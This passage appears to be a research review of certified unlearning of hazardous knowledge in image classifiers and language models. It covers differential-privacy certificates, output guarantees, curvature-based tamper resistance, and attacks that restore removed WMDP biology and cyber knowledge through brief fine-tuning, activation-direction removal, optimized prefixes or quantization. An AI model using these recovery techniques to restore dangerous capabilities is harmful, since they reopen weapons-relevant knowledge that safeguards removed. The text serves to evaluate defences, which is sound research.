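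They also froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on public photographs and trained only a new three-layer head of roughly 20,000 weights. Noisy fine-tuning of the head reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Training the head with differential privacy never got above 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a much looser ε of 50. As with Guo's film reviews, the certificate covers the whole model only because nobody will ask to delete the public data used to train the frozen part.

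Small networks help because √d is only about 141 for 20,000 weights, compared with about 3,300 for ResNet-18. The noisy phase is also short, at under 100 steps, and in many settings strong weight decay shrinks the noise from earlier steps along with the old weights. Even so, accuracy was almost zero at the end of the noisy phase in the CIFAR-10 run that Koloskova and colleagues plot. Ordinary fine-tuning then made the network usable again.

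In at least one of their CIFAR-10 settings, very little useful information can survive the noise. Weight decay halves the weights in each of 11 steps, so a vector that starts with length 20 shrinks to about 0.01, while each step adds noise with a length of about 36. Nearly all the useful information in the final network must then come from the fine-tuning. They read the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survives, but the saving over retraining may just mean that the noisy weights are a good random starting point.

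The noise levels that Koloskova and colleagues list also look too low for the stated guarantee. One MNIST setting has C0 = 0.01, C1 = 100, γ = 0.0001 and a single noisy step. The formula gives a σ of about 0.20, but the paper lists 0.028. Koloskova and colleagues say they use a more precise calculation in practice, but a lemma in their appendix gives the exact worst case for a single Gaussian step. With σ = 0.028 and ε = 1, that lemma gives a δ of about 0.29, while the stated δ is 0.00001. Reaching the stated δ would take a σ of about 0.15, so the reported accuracies probably go with a weaker guarantee than the paper states.

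They acknowledge that the dependence on the number of weights makes the method hard to scale to very large models.

### Accuracy collapse in larger networks

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, tried noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, an image classifier with about 5.5 million weights. Like today's language models, it is a transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% once the noisy phase began, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it. Much longer fine-tuning might have, but at some point that amounts to retraining.

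They trace part of the collapse to a minimum noise level. For a fixed learning rate, each step needs at least this much noise, however many steps the developer takes. With weak weight decay, the minimum σ² is roughly proportional to γC0C1. This minimum comes from the method of proof, and they note that another analysis might lower it.

The second problem Dolgova and Stich identify is the strength of the guarantee. The proof works for any two starting points within the clipping limit, including a set of random weights. If a few steps of noisy fine-tuning reliably turned a trained model into a good unlearned one, the guarantee would imply that they work almost as well from random weights. The developer would then have found a much faster way to train from scratch. They conclude that such a guarantee can't normally provide both good accuracy and a large speedup over retraining. They call this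 a structural tension, not a strict impossibility, because retraining might reach a slightly less reliable result much more quickly.

This matters more for a language model than for an image classifier. The starting weights contain everything the model learned in pretraining, its long first phase of training on general text. Noise that hides the starting weights hides all of that knowledge, including useful chemistry as well as how to make chemical weapons. The developer would then have to teach the model the useful part again from the retain set, which could take almost as much compute as pretraining.

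### Noise in one block at a time

Dolgova and Stich's first remedy is to divide the weights into k blocks and run the noisy phase on one block at a time, holding the others fixed. (In most of their experiments, the blocks are sets of perpendicular directions in weight space, not groups of individual weights.) The noise per weight stays the same, but with four blocks each step disturbs only a quarter of the weights, which halves the length of the noise vector. The privacy losses of the blocks add up, but the total is unchanged because each block contains only about 1/√k of the length of the starting gap, and hiding that share adds only about 1/k as much privacy loss.

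The second remedy replaces the worst-case gap of 2C0 with an estimate of the actual distance between the trained and retrained models. Dolgova and Stich train ten pairs of models, using the same random seed and data order within each pair. One model is trained on the original data and the other on data with the forget set replaced by retained records. They measure the distance between the final weights in each pair and choose a cautiously high value for the estimate.

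This makes the certificate conditional on a measurement. Even if the two models in each of the ten pairs ended up within some distance of each other, that would show with 95% confidence only that at least about 74% of future pairs would do so, far below the 99.999% that a failure probability of 0.00001 requires. If the estimate is too low, the developer can recalculate the guarantee without repeating the unlearning, but doubling the distance quadruples the privacy loss. Ten pairs of full training runs are also infeasible for a large language model.

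Stability theory could replace the measurement with a proof, because the distance is a form of algorithmic stability, which measures how far the weights move when some of the data change. Dolgova and Stich list known bounds for convex losses and for some shallow networks, but no general bound covers all architectures and training methods. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead follows the training run step by step and computes a region that must contain every set of weights the run could have reached if certain records had been missing, added or altered. If every model in the region gives the same answer to a question, removing those records could not have changed the answer. For a hazardous question that the model answers correctly, this would prove that deleting those records would not stop it from answering correctly.

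The block method works much better than adding noise to all the weights at once. Dolgova and Stich use the estimated distance for both, so the comparison isolates the effect of the blocks. On MNIST, they made a network with 4.36 million weights unlearn every image of the digit 5, with ε = 75. Test accuracy was 14% with noise in all the weights at once, 88% with blocks, and 89% after retraining. For ViT-Tiny with four blocks and ε = 50, accuracy fell to about 42% during the noisy phase and recovered to about 90%. With ε = 30, it fell to about 21% and recovered to 89%. On ResNet-18, unlearning one class of photographs took 0.8 minutes on average and left an average test accuracy of 83.8%, while retraining took 44 minutes and reached 85.3%.

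But these values of ε are enormous. The factor e^ε is 2.72 for ε = 1 but about ten trillion for ε = 30. At ε = 30, if the reference procedure had a 2% chance of producing a model that answers a dangerous question, the unlearned model could answer it every time without violating the guarantee. For ResNet-18, ε is 165,000, which guarantees practically nothing. Dolgova and Stich also check their models with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in the training data, and find no trace of the deleted images. These attacks provide decent evidence of forgetting that the certificate does not.

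### When the training data are gone

Noisy fine-tuning needs the retain set, which a company building on somebody else's open model may never have had. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a substitute dataset that resembles the original. The method takes a Newton step and then adds noise. As in Guo's method, the gradient is computed from the forget set alone, but the Hessian has to be computed from the substitute data. The less the substitute data resemble the original, the more noise the method adds.

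The method loses little accuracy in their tests, most of which train a linear classifier on top of a ResNet-18. In one CIFAR-10 test, the unlearned classifier scored 76.1% and the retrained one 76.2%. But the proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a known total variation distance between the two data distributions. In practice the developer can only estimate that distance from the model and the substitute data, and Basaran and colleagues concede that this may weaken the guarantee. For hazardous knowledge, the estimate would have to cover all of a language model's training data, which the developer may know little about.

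### Language models with private training

The most direct attempt on language models, *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025), adds noise during the original training rather than during unlearning. The developer first trains a base model with differential privacy and saves a copy, then fine-tunes the model on the same data without that protection to produce the version that users get. When a deletion request arrives, the developer discards that version and fine-tunes the saved base model on the retain set alone. The forget set has affected the new model only through the private training, so the differential privacy guarantee carries over.

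They implemented the private stage in two ways. One is DP-SGD, the standard method, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum. The other replaces revealing phrases in the training text with similar ones chosen at random. They tested both on Microsoft's Phi-1.5B, but only the second on Meta's Llama2-7B because DP-SGD required too much computation for a larger model. The data came from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Deletion took 5 epochs for Phi and 3 for Llama2, compared with 10 and 6 to train on the retain set without the private stage. Performance was close to that of the retrained reference.

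These are by far the largest models with a formal guarantee of this kind, but the guarantee covers only the fictitious authors. Al Mahmud and colleagues could not afford to train a language model from scratch, so they started from models that Microsoft and Meta had already trained without differential privacy. Any knowledge of virology in Phi or Llama2 came from that earlier training, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. To extend the guarantee to that knowledge, a developer would have to run all of pretraining with differential privacy.

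The models also seem to have learned very little in the private stage. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match, Phi scored 0.45 before it saw any TOFU data and 0.42 after the private stage. Fine-tuning on the unprotected data raised this to nearly 1. With DP-SGD, the results hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 100, as one would expect if the models learned almost everything during that fine-tuning. It is easy to guarantee that a base model holds no details about an author if it has barely learned about any of them.

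The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows, because differential privacy protects one record at a time. Koloskova and colleagues point out that protecting k records together multiplies ε by k. Each fictitious author has 20 question-and-answer pairs, so an ε of 0.5 per pair becomes 10 for one author. For a forget set of 5% of the data, or 200 pairs, it becomes 100. Al Mahmud and colleagues cite the inventors of differential privacy, who consider values of ε above 10 too weak to protect much.

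Their aim also differs from capability removal. The model is meant to lose specific details but keep the general meaning, which is usually enough for privacy and copyright. With weapons knowledge, the general meaning may be the dangerous part. A weapons-making method that many documents describe could survive private training because no single document affects the model much.

### Audits in place of proofs

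Some recent work on language models offers statistical evidence without a formal bound. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask whether a company can show a user that it has deleted the user's data. They score each answer by how much less likely the unlearned model is to produce it than the original model. They count the deletion as auditable if answers from the forget set score clearly higher than those from the retain set. They tested eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, using models with up to eight billion weights. On TOFU, no method combined auditability with thorough forgetting, good performance on other data and resistance to attempts to detect the deletion.

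Tiwary and colleagues then train the weaker methods directly to produce the gap in scores, so a good audit score shows that the developer changed the model in the intended way, but not that the knowledge is gone. Their final system uses the original model to draft each answer and drafts again if the score is too high, so the original weights stay in use with everything they learned from the forget set. A company could pass this audit for hazardous knowledge while keeping the knowledge on its servers, but it could not safely publish the weights.

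### The largest certificates so far

The table compares the guarantees for networks. Each ε is the stated value, and for Al Mahmud and colleagues it applies to a single record.

| Work | Model | Weights | Data covered | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koloskova and colleagues | Small image classifiers | 4,000 and 20,000 | All training images | 1 |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Head on a frozen ResNet-18 | About 20,000 | Images used to train the head | 1 |
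| Dolgova and Stich | MNIST classifier | 4.36 million | All training images | 30 to 90 |
| Dolgova and Stich | ViT-Tiny | About 5.5 million | CIFAR-10, not earlier training | 30 to 90 |
| Dolgova and Stich | ResNet-18 | About 11 million | CIFAR-10 | 165,000 |
| Al Mahmud and colleagues | Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B | 1 to 7 billion | Fictitious authors, not pretraining | 0.5 to 100 |

A limited search of research preprints found no certificate that covers a whole language model, including its pretraining, on a hazardous-knowledge task such as WMDP. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of literature up to mid-2026, is consistent with this. It defines true forgetting as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and treats this as the minimum meaningful defence against the extraction of hazardous knowledge. The survey focuses on gradient-based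 methods, the most common kind for language models, and finds none that reliably achieves true forgetting.

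## The case for other guarantees: on outputs and on resistance to retraining

The certificates described so far all compare the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set. Some researchers would rather prove a limit on what the model can output, or on how easily further training restores the knowledge, regardless of what data the model was trained on.

### Bounding the outputs

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue for guarantees on outputs. They start from the fact that a small change in a model's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour. For example, a model with two weights that computes f(x) = a·b·x, with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, returns its input unchanged. Adding 0.001 to b hardly moves the weights but doubles the output. Real networks can be very sensitive too. When Alkhatib and colleagues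 flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, the weights moved by at most 2% of their total length, but accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points.

This is a good argument against methods that only bring the weights close to the retrained ones. Alkhatib and colleagues also apply it to (ε,δ)-certified unlearning, but it fails there because that certificate limits how much the probability of any behaviour can differ from its probability under retraining. They show that a certified model and a retrained one rely on different parts of the same photograph. But two retraining runs might differ just as much, and comparing one model of each kind can't test a claim about probabilities.

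Their objection to the retrained reference itself is much stronger. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons photographs, draws a recognizable SpongeBob. Its training data contain no copyrighted SpongeBob pictures to delete, but the copyright owner still has a complaint. A language model that can work out weapons knowledge from ordinary chemistry texts poses the same problem.

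Alkhatib and colleagues propose to define unlearning by two rates instead. A grader scores each answer, and an answer passes if its score reaches a threshold. The unlearned model must satisfy

Pr[pass on retain data] ≥ 1 − α and Pr[fail on forget data] ≥ β.

For hazardous knowledge, the natural score is correctness. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.98, the model must get at least 95% of ordinary questions right and at most 2% of hazardous ones. The definition doesn't involve a retrained model, so an auditor with suitable test questions can check both rates without training one. Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest grading for toxicity or privacy leaks, but the definition as written doesn't fit those cases, because it requires a property to be common on the retain data and rare on the forget data, and toxic answers are unwanted on both.

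### How calibration gives a guarantee

Their main example of an output guarantee is split conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that has a known chance of including the right one. The developer sets aside calibration examples not used in training and scores how badly the model did on each, for instance as one minus the probability it gave to the right answer. With n examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 999 examples and a 5% error rate, k is 1,000 × 0.95, or 950.

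Suppose the 950th smallest score is 0.9. The set for a new question then contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 10%. If the model gives four answers 60%, 25%, 11% and 4%, the set contains the first three. The guarantee holds because a new question from the same source as the calibration questions is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its score has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This reasoning requires no assumptions about the model, so it works for a non-convex network of any size.

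Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025), in *Conformal Unlearning*, apply the method to forgetting. They want the sets to contain the right answer on most retain data and to miss it on most forget data. The forget data must share some feature, such as a class or topic, and they do not recommend the method for scattered individual records. It therefore suits capability removal better than privacy requests.

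Retraining can fail their test. In an ImageNet experiment in the 2026 paper by Alkhatib and colleagues, retraining cut accuracy on the forgotten images from 84% to 33%, but the sets missed the right label only about 8% of the time, up from 6%. They call this "fake unlearning" and take it as a sign that the model retains a lot of information about the forgotten images.

That conclusion follows only if the sets are small. A model that guesses blindly among four answers gives each of them 25%, so its sets contain all four and never miss. In the earlier paper, Alkhatib and colleagues address this with a version of the definition that counts only sets below a chosen size. Calibration also limits how much forgetting the sets can show. If a tenth of the calibration data concern the forget topic and the overall error rate is 5%, the sets can miss at most half of the answers on that topic, because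 any more would break the overall guarantee. The earlier paper's proof that perfect forgetting is achievable covers only a regression example under strong assumptions. For other models, the paper offers a training method but doesn't prove that it reaches the required rates.

A language model writes free text, so there is no short list of answers from which to build a set. A developer can still bound the rate of hazardous answers by counting them in a random sample of questions. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce none, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would give that result less than 5% of the time.

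### When an adversary chooses the questions

All of these guarantees depend on future questions resembling the calibration questions, and an attacker has no reason to ask similar ones. A model can meet a 1% bound on hazardous answers even if one style of question, making up 0.5% of the calibration set, gets a hazardous answer every time. An attacker who discovers that style can ask only questions of that kind and succeed every time without violating the bound.

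Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. *Leak@k* (2025) measures this effect by drawing up to 128 answers to the same question and scoring the most revealing one. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, the original model's average score rose from 0.29 for one answer to 0.89 for 128. For a model retrained without the forget set, it rose from 0.17 to 0.62. The retrained model never saw the facts, so its gains must come from lucky guesses, which are useful only to someone who can recognize a right answer. A certificate that covers single answers should therefore also state how many attempts it allows.

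One of the three objections that Alkhatib and colleagues answer is that privacy law concerns how a company uses data as well as what its model outputs. They leave this to separate research on robustness, and it hardly matters for weapons knowledge. Another is that somebody has to specify the harm in advance. They reply that deletion certificates also assume some idea of the harm without stating it, and that stating it is better.

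Advocates of output guarantees concede that adversarial questions are a real problem, but consider it manageable with versions of conformal prediction that allow for a shift in the data. Those versions either need some knowledge of the shift or weaken the guarantee more as the shift grows. An attacker who keeps repeating one odd phrasing produces questions whose total variation distance from the calibration data is close to 1, and correcting for a shift that large makes the bound uninformative. These methods can therefore handle gradual changes in what ordinary users ask, but not deliberate attacks.

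The grader is another source of error. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds the chance that an image generator produces a forbidden concept by adding two probabilities: that the system fails to steer the prompt away from the concept, and that the generator produces it even when the steering works. Classifiers estimate both, so the bound must include their error rates as well as the sampling uncertainty. If each classifier is wrong 2% of the time, the bound can't fall below 4%, even if the tests find no failures. Judging whether a long technical answer would help someone make a weapon is probably harder than recognizing a cartoon character in an image.

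Alkhatib and colleagues allow a developer to achieve the required rates by any method, including a filter on the answers. That is reasonable for a closed model, but anyone who holds the weights can switch the filter off. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much the outputs reveal about a hazardous fact and a lower limit on how much information about it remains in the hidden states, the network's intermediate results. Changes to the last part of the network can make the upper limit very small, but the lower limit depends only on the earlier layers. A model can therefore pass an output test even though someone with the weights could still read the knowledge from the hidden states or restore it with a little training.

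### Making fine-tuning slow

For open-weight models, a more useful guarantee would be that restoring the hazardous knowledge takes at least a certain amount of work. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measure that work in fine-tuning steps and relate it to the curvature of the loss.

We can picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. A step that is too long overshoots and climbs the opposite side, so the steepest direction limits the step size. Progress along the floor determines how long the descent takes. If the curvature is 1,000 across the valley and 1 along it, a safe step size is about 1/1,000. Each step covers a thousandth of the remaining distance along the floor, so halving that distance takes about 700 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single step would reach the bottom.

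Classical theory expresses this through the smoothness constant L, which is at least as large as the largest curvature. Let R be the distance from the starting weights to the target and e the required precision. In Rosati and colleagues' form, ordinary gradient descent needs about (LR/e)² steps to find a nearly flat point. The best method that uses only gradients needs about √(2LR²/e) steps on a convex loss. Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies the first step count by 100 million and the second by 100.

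Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can raise the curvature of a model's loss by changing its weight matrices. The maximum curvature is at least the largest factor by which a chosen matrix can stretch a vector, multiplied by terms that depend on the neighbouring parts of the network and how well they align with that matrix. Their method, SpecDef, enlarges parts of a few matrices and compensates elsewhere, so the model computes the same function but its loss is much more sharply curved. This is meant to force anyone fine-tuning the model to take steps so small that they are lost to rounding error.

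So they prove that the released model's answers stay the same and that its loss is at least as curved as the developer intended. The conclusion that fine-tuning will be slow relies on the classical formulas for how many steps are enough in the worst case, so fine-tuning a particular model could still be faster. A certificate of resistance would need a lower bound on the attacker's steps, which is harder to prove.

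The experiments support the conclusion for ordinary fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning and tried to restore its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP to 60%. Each of ten earlier defences failed at some learning rate. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, every run broke the model within about 20 steps at all five learning rates they tried, and accuracy stayed near 20%. They count a broken model as a success for the defence because it is no use to the attacker. Before any fine-tuning, SpecDef changed scores on general benchmarks by about one point at most, even with a multiplier of a billion. It also worked on a model with 20 billion weights, and optimizers that adapt to curvature didn't defeat it at high settings.

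A multiplier that is too low can speed up relearning, because it makes the slopes larger but not yet unmanageable. A high multiplier blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless customization that many people download open models to do.

### The limit against a knowledgeable attacker

Rosati and colleagues also prove that their approach can't provide security. Under standard assumptions about the network and its data, a defence can raise the curvature without limit while keeping the model's answers only by acting on the weight matrices. An attacker who understands this can undo the effect and restore fast training, and the computation this takes grows linearly with the size of the model. The theorem therefore covers a broad class of defences, including SpecDef.

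That overhead is modest in practice. For a small model that started with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest setting tested raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time for each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The defender can't prevent this by choosing a higher setting, because the attacker's overhead rises only with the logarithm of the multiplier.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from security, where somebody is. SpecDef could keep a customer from accidentally removing a safeguard, but it wouldn't stop a state weapons programme. They suggest that security will require methods that don't rely on slowing training, such as hardware checks or encryption.

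Removing the information completely does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, as a later paper by an overlapping team shows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-weight model, f(x) = a·b·x, where the input x is +1 or −1 and the right answer equals the input. With a = 0, the model outputs 0 for either input, whatever the value of b, so its outputs contain no information about the answer. But b determines whether the model can relearn. If b = 1, a single gradient step of size 1 changes a to 1 and every answer is right. If b = 0, the gradient is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them.

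Rosati and colleagues found a milder version of this in real language models. They took two models from O'Brien and colleagues with 6.9 billion weights each, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and fine-tuned both on WMDP biology questions. The unfiltered model reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 updates and the filtered one after 150. When they rewrote the unfiltered model's weights in a different form that computes the same function, it needed 225 updates. These are medians of only three runs, but they show that the speed of relearning depends partly on the form in which the developer writes the weights. A certificate therefore has to hold for whichever equivalent form relearns fastest among those an attacker can easily reach.

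### Predicting which models relearn

Other researchers have tried to explain why some unlearned models relearn faster than others. Their theories don't yet provide guarantees, but a good theory could show what a guarantee should measure.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each piece of text. A few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation between these lists, and many minor components account for the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses over 90% of those changes while leaving more of the minor ones in place. They derive a formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses in a given direction:

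recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσ² = 0.1, relearning reverses 95% of the change in 30 steps. A direction with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3% in that time, and takes 3,000 steps to reach 95%.

The formula assumes that the network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, and that the attacker's data vary along the same main directions as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that linearity is only a first-order approximation. The formula also predicts that every direction with some variance eventually recovers. They argue that minor components still stay lost because they contain details specific to single examples, which cancel out when an attacker trains on many related examples. This argument is plausible for isolated facts, but less so for a method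 that many documents describe.

Their remedy removes the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. They tested it by unlearning a set of questions, fine-tuning the model on 80% of them and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%. RMU and MLP Breaking are existing unlearning methods that disrupt representations. CIR, also an existing technique, filters the dominant components out of each weight update.

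| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with the remedy | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and the remedy | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The result in the last row is impressive, and the model lost little general knowledge. Removing random or intermediate components instead of the dominant ones left accuracy at about 37% after relearning, which supports the theory. But the remedy did almost nothing for RMU alone, where the theory suggests it should also have helped. Most of the improvement over plain unlearning comes from CIR.

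Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, look at the weights instead. Earlier work suggested that an unlearned model resists relearning better the further its weights have moved from the original. Chen and colleagues object that random damage also moves the weights a long way. Their measure, the forget-retain alignment gap, is high when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter more for the forget data than for the retain data.

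The reasoning is that gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the signal entering it. If a weight receives a signal only when the model processes text about viruses, fine-tuning on cookery texts does not change it, so the effect of unlearning on that weight survives. Chen and colleagues note that this argument is local and weakens once the attacker has some of the forget data, because those data send a signal into the same weights again.

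They therefore tested the measure against attackers with both kinds of data. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount of knowledge recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that attackers always recovered less from models with higher scores. Without the models made by their own pruning method, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10. But all 30 were versions of two small Llama models trained on text about fictitious authors. The measure is also much better at separating methods that change a few chosen weights from methods that change nearly all of them than at ranking methods within the second group, so much of the correlation may reflect that one division.

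On a larger model and the cybersecurity part of WMDP, their pruning method cut accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after fine-tuning on retain data alone. Fine-tuning did not undo the edit, but accuracy remained well above the 25% expected from guessing, and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

The explanations also differ on which training data can revive forgotten knowledge. An earlier benchmark study concluded that the main factor was topic, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect to syntax. Fine-tuning on questions about other people in the same format restored the forgotten facts, while questions about the same people in a different format did not. If this holds for hazardous knowledge, a guarantee that covers only fine-tuning on biology would be too narrow, because harmless questions with the right sentence structure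 could also restore the knowledge.

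## The case for testing by attack

No proof so far covers hazardous knowledge in a whole language model, and theories of relearning only help to predict which models will resist it. Some researchers conclude that a claim of unlearning should be believed only to the extent that the model has withstood serious attempts to recover the knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) counts unlearning as failed if even one method restores a substantial part of the lost accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data with little or no connection to the missing knowledge.

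The restriction on data matters because anyone can teach a model virology by training it on enough virology papers. An attack is evidence against an unlearning method only if the attacker recovers more knowledge than they supplied. Attackers usually supply very little in an extraction attack, which doesn't change the model's weights. A relearning attack trains the model further, so what its result shows depends on what the training data contain.

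### Early recoveries

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed the effect with the Harry Potter novels. They trained Llama-2-7B on the novels and related text, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that left out every sentence naming Hermione Granger. In one example, the unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After fine-tuning, it answered "Hermione Granger" again. The attack recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was light, but it worked less well the further unlearning had moved the model from the original.

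They then tested the attack on hazardous knowledge, using WMDP and two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, either by downloading it or through a company's fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. The attacker's training data were general paragraphs based on public articles, with no direct answers to the test questions. On one question, GPT-4 scored the original model's answer 8, the unlearned model's 1, and the attacked model's 8. But the score measures how relevant an answer is to the question, so a wrong answer can score high.

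Łucki and colleagues measured accuracy instead, on WMDP's biology questions, and gave the attacker the weights of an unlearned Zephyr-7B. Their main target was RMU, the method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP. RMU trains a model so that hazardous text pushes its internal activations in a random direction, while its activations on other text change little. RMU cut accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above guessing. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on ten samples from the retain set raised accuracy to 61.6%, and fine-tuning it on five samples from the forget set instead raised accuracy to 62.4%. So few samples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model must have kept most of the knowledge.

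Their extraction attacks support this conclusion without any training. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found a direction in each layer along which the two differed, and removed it while the unlearned model ran. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, as high as before unlearning. An attacker who has the original model does not need the unlearned one, but Łucki and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that works without the original. They also optimized a prefix on six questions and placed it in front of all the others, which raised accuracy to 53.9%.

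They ran the same attacks on a model with ordinary safety training, which teaches it to refuse hazardous questions. Most of the attacks recovered less knowledge from this model than from the RMU model. With ten retain samples, for instance, the safety-trained model reached 57.0%. RMU did clearly better in only one test, an attempt to read the answer from the model's intermediate layers. The score was 48.2% for the safety-trained model and 31.8% for the RMU model, so a tester who relied on that test alone would have concluded that RMU had removed nearly everything.

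### Telling hidden knowledge from new knowledge

Even loosely related training data might teach a model something that helps with the test. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a cleaner design, in which the tester makes the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tunes it on 80% of them and measures its accuracy on the other 20%. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) describes and reuses this design.

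Suppose the facts are the birth years of 100 people, and unlearning cuts the model's accuracy from 70% to 25%. Training on 80 of the birth years can't teach the other 20. If accuracy on those 20 returns to 65%, the model must have kept them and lost only the ability to produce them. If it stays at 25%, the attack has found no hidden knowledge, though another attack might. According to Łucki and colleagues, RMU and two other methods failed Deeb and Roger's test.

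The design works best when the facts are independent of one another, as birth years are. WMDP's questions are less independent. Deeb and Roger removed duplicates, because a question that appears in both parts would give its answer away. They also removed questions that test skill, because practice on some problems can improve a model's performance on others. The design is therefore better at testing knowledge of isolated facts than the ability to plan an experiment or find the fault in a failed one. Those abilities may matter more to someone trying to make a weapon.

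Fine-tuning can also teach a model how to handle the format of a test. One way to estimate this effect is to give the same training to a model that never unlearned anything.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

The 2026 experiments by Rosati and colleagues, which accompany their theory of curvature, include such a model. They assumed full access to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trained on WMDP biology data until accuracy passed 60%. The RMU model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 65.1% in about 23 training steps. They also attacked a model trained with TAR, a method designed for this threat. TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The TAR model's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 61.8% in about 66 steps. Because each run ended soon after accuracy passed 60%, these figures show how quickly it returned but not how high it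 could go.

The original model, which had no unlearning to reverse, also improved under this training, from 48.2% to 60.9% in ten steps. Testing on held-out questions would stop the training from simply supplying the answers, but the model could still learn the format or pick up related biology. RMU's gain of 39 points is three times the original model's, and 23 steps seem unlikely to teach that much biology from nothing. Most of RMU's gain is probably recovered knowledge, though the experiment can't show exactly how much.

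The division may matter little to a regulator. Someone with a few hundred suitable questions can quickly train the unlearned model to score about as well on WMDP biology as the original does after the same training. The experiment doesn't show whether people without such data could do the same.

Scores are also best compared within a single paper. Rosati and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scores 48.2% on WMDP biology before any unlearning, while other work from 2026 reports 76.3%. Choices such as which questions to include and how to score the answers can easily produce a gap that large.

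### Recovery by compression

Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attack. Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, commonly by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which can be stored in four bits. If the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that compressing unlearned models to four bits could produce recoveries of up to 83%.

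In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) repeated the test on WMDP with newer models. They calculate that when unlearning spreads its changes over all eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B without harming other abilities, the typical change is about 380 times smaller than the narrowest gap between levels. By this calculation, compression should undo nearly all of the unlearning.

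Compression did not restore most of the biology knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B had lost. The largest recovery on the biology questions was from 26.0% to 31.0%, compared with 76.3% before unlearning. It occurred with gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict hazardous text badly, and which had already ruined the model. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, had fallen from 60.3% to 23.5%, which is no better than guessing. With most other methods, the biology score changed by less than three points, and in some cases it fell slightly after compression. The largest recovery in any of the WMDP tests was on cybersecurity in Qwen-3-8B, where the score after unlearning with the SimNPO method rose from 27.0% to about 40%.

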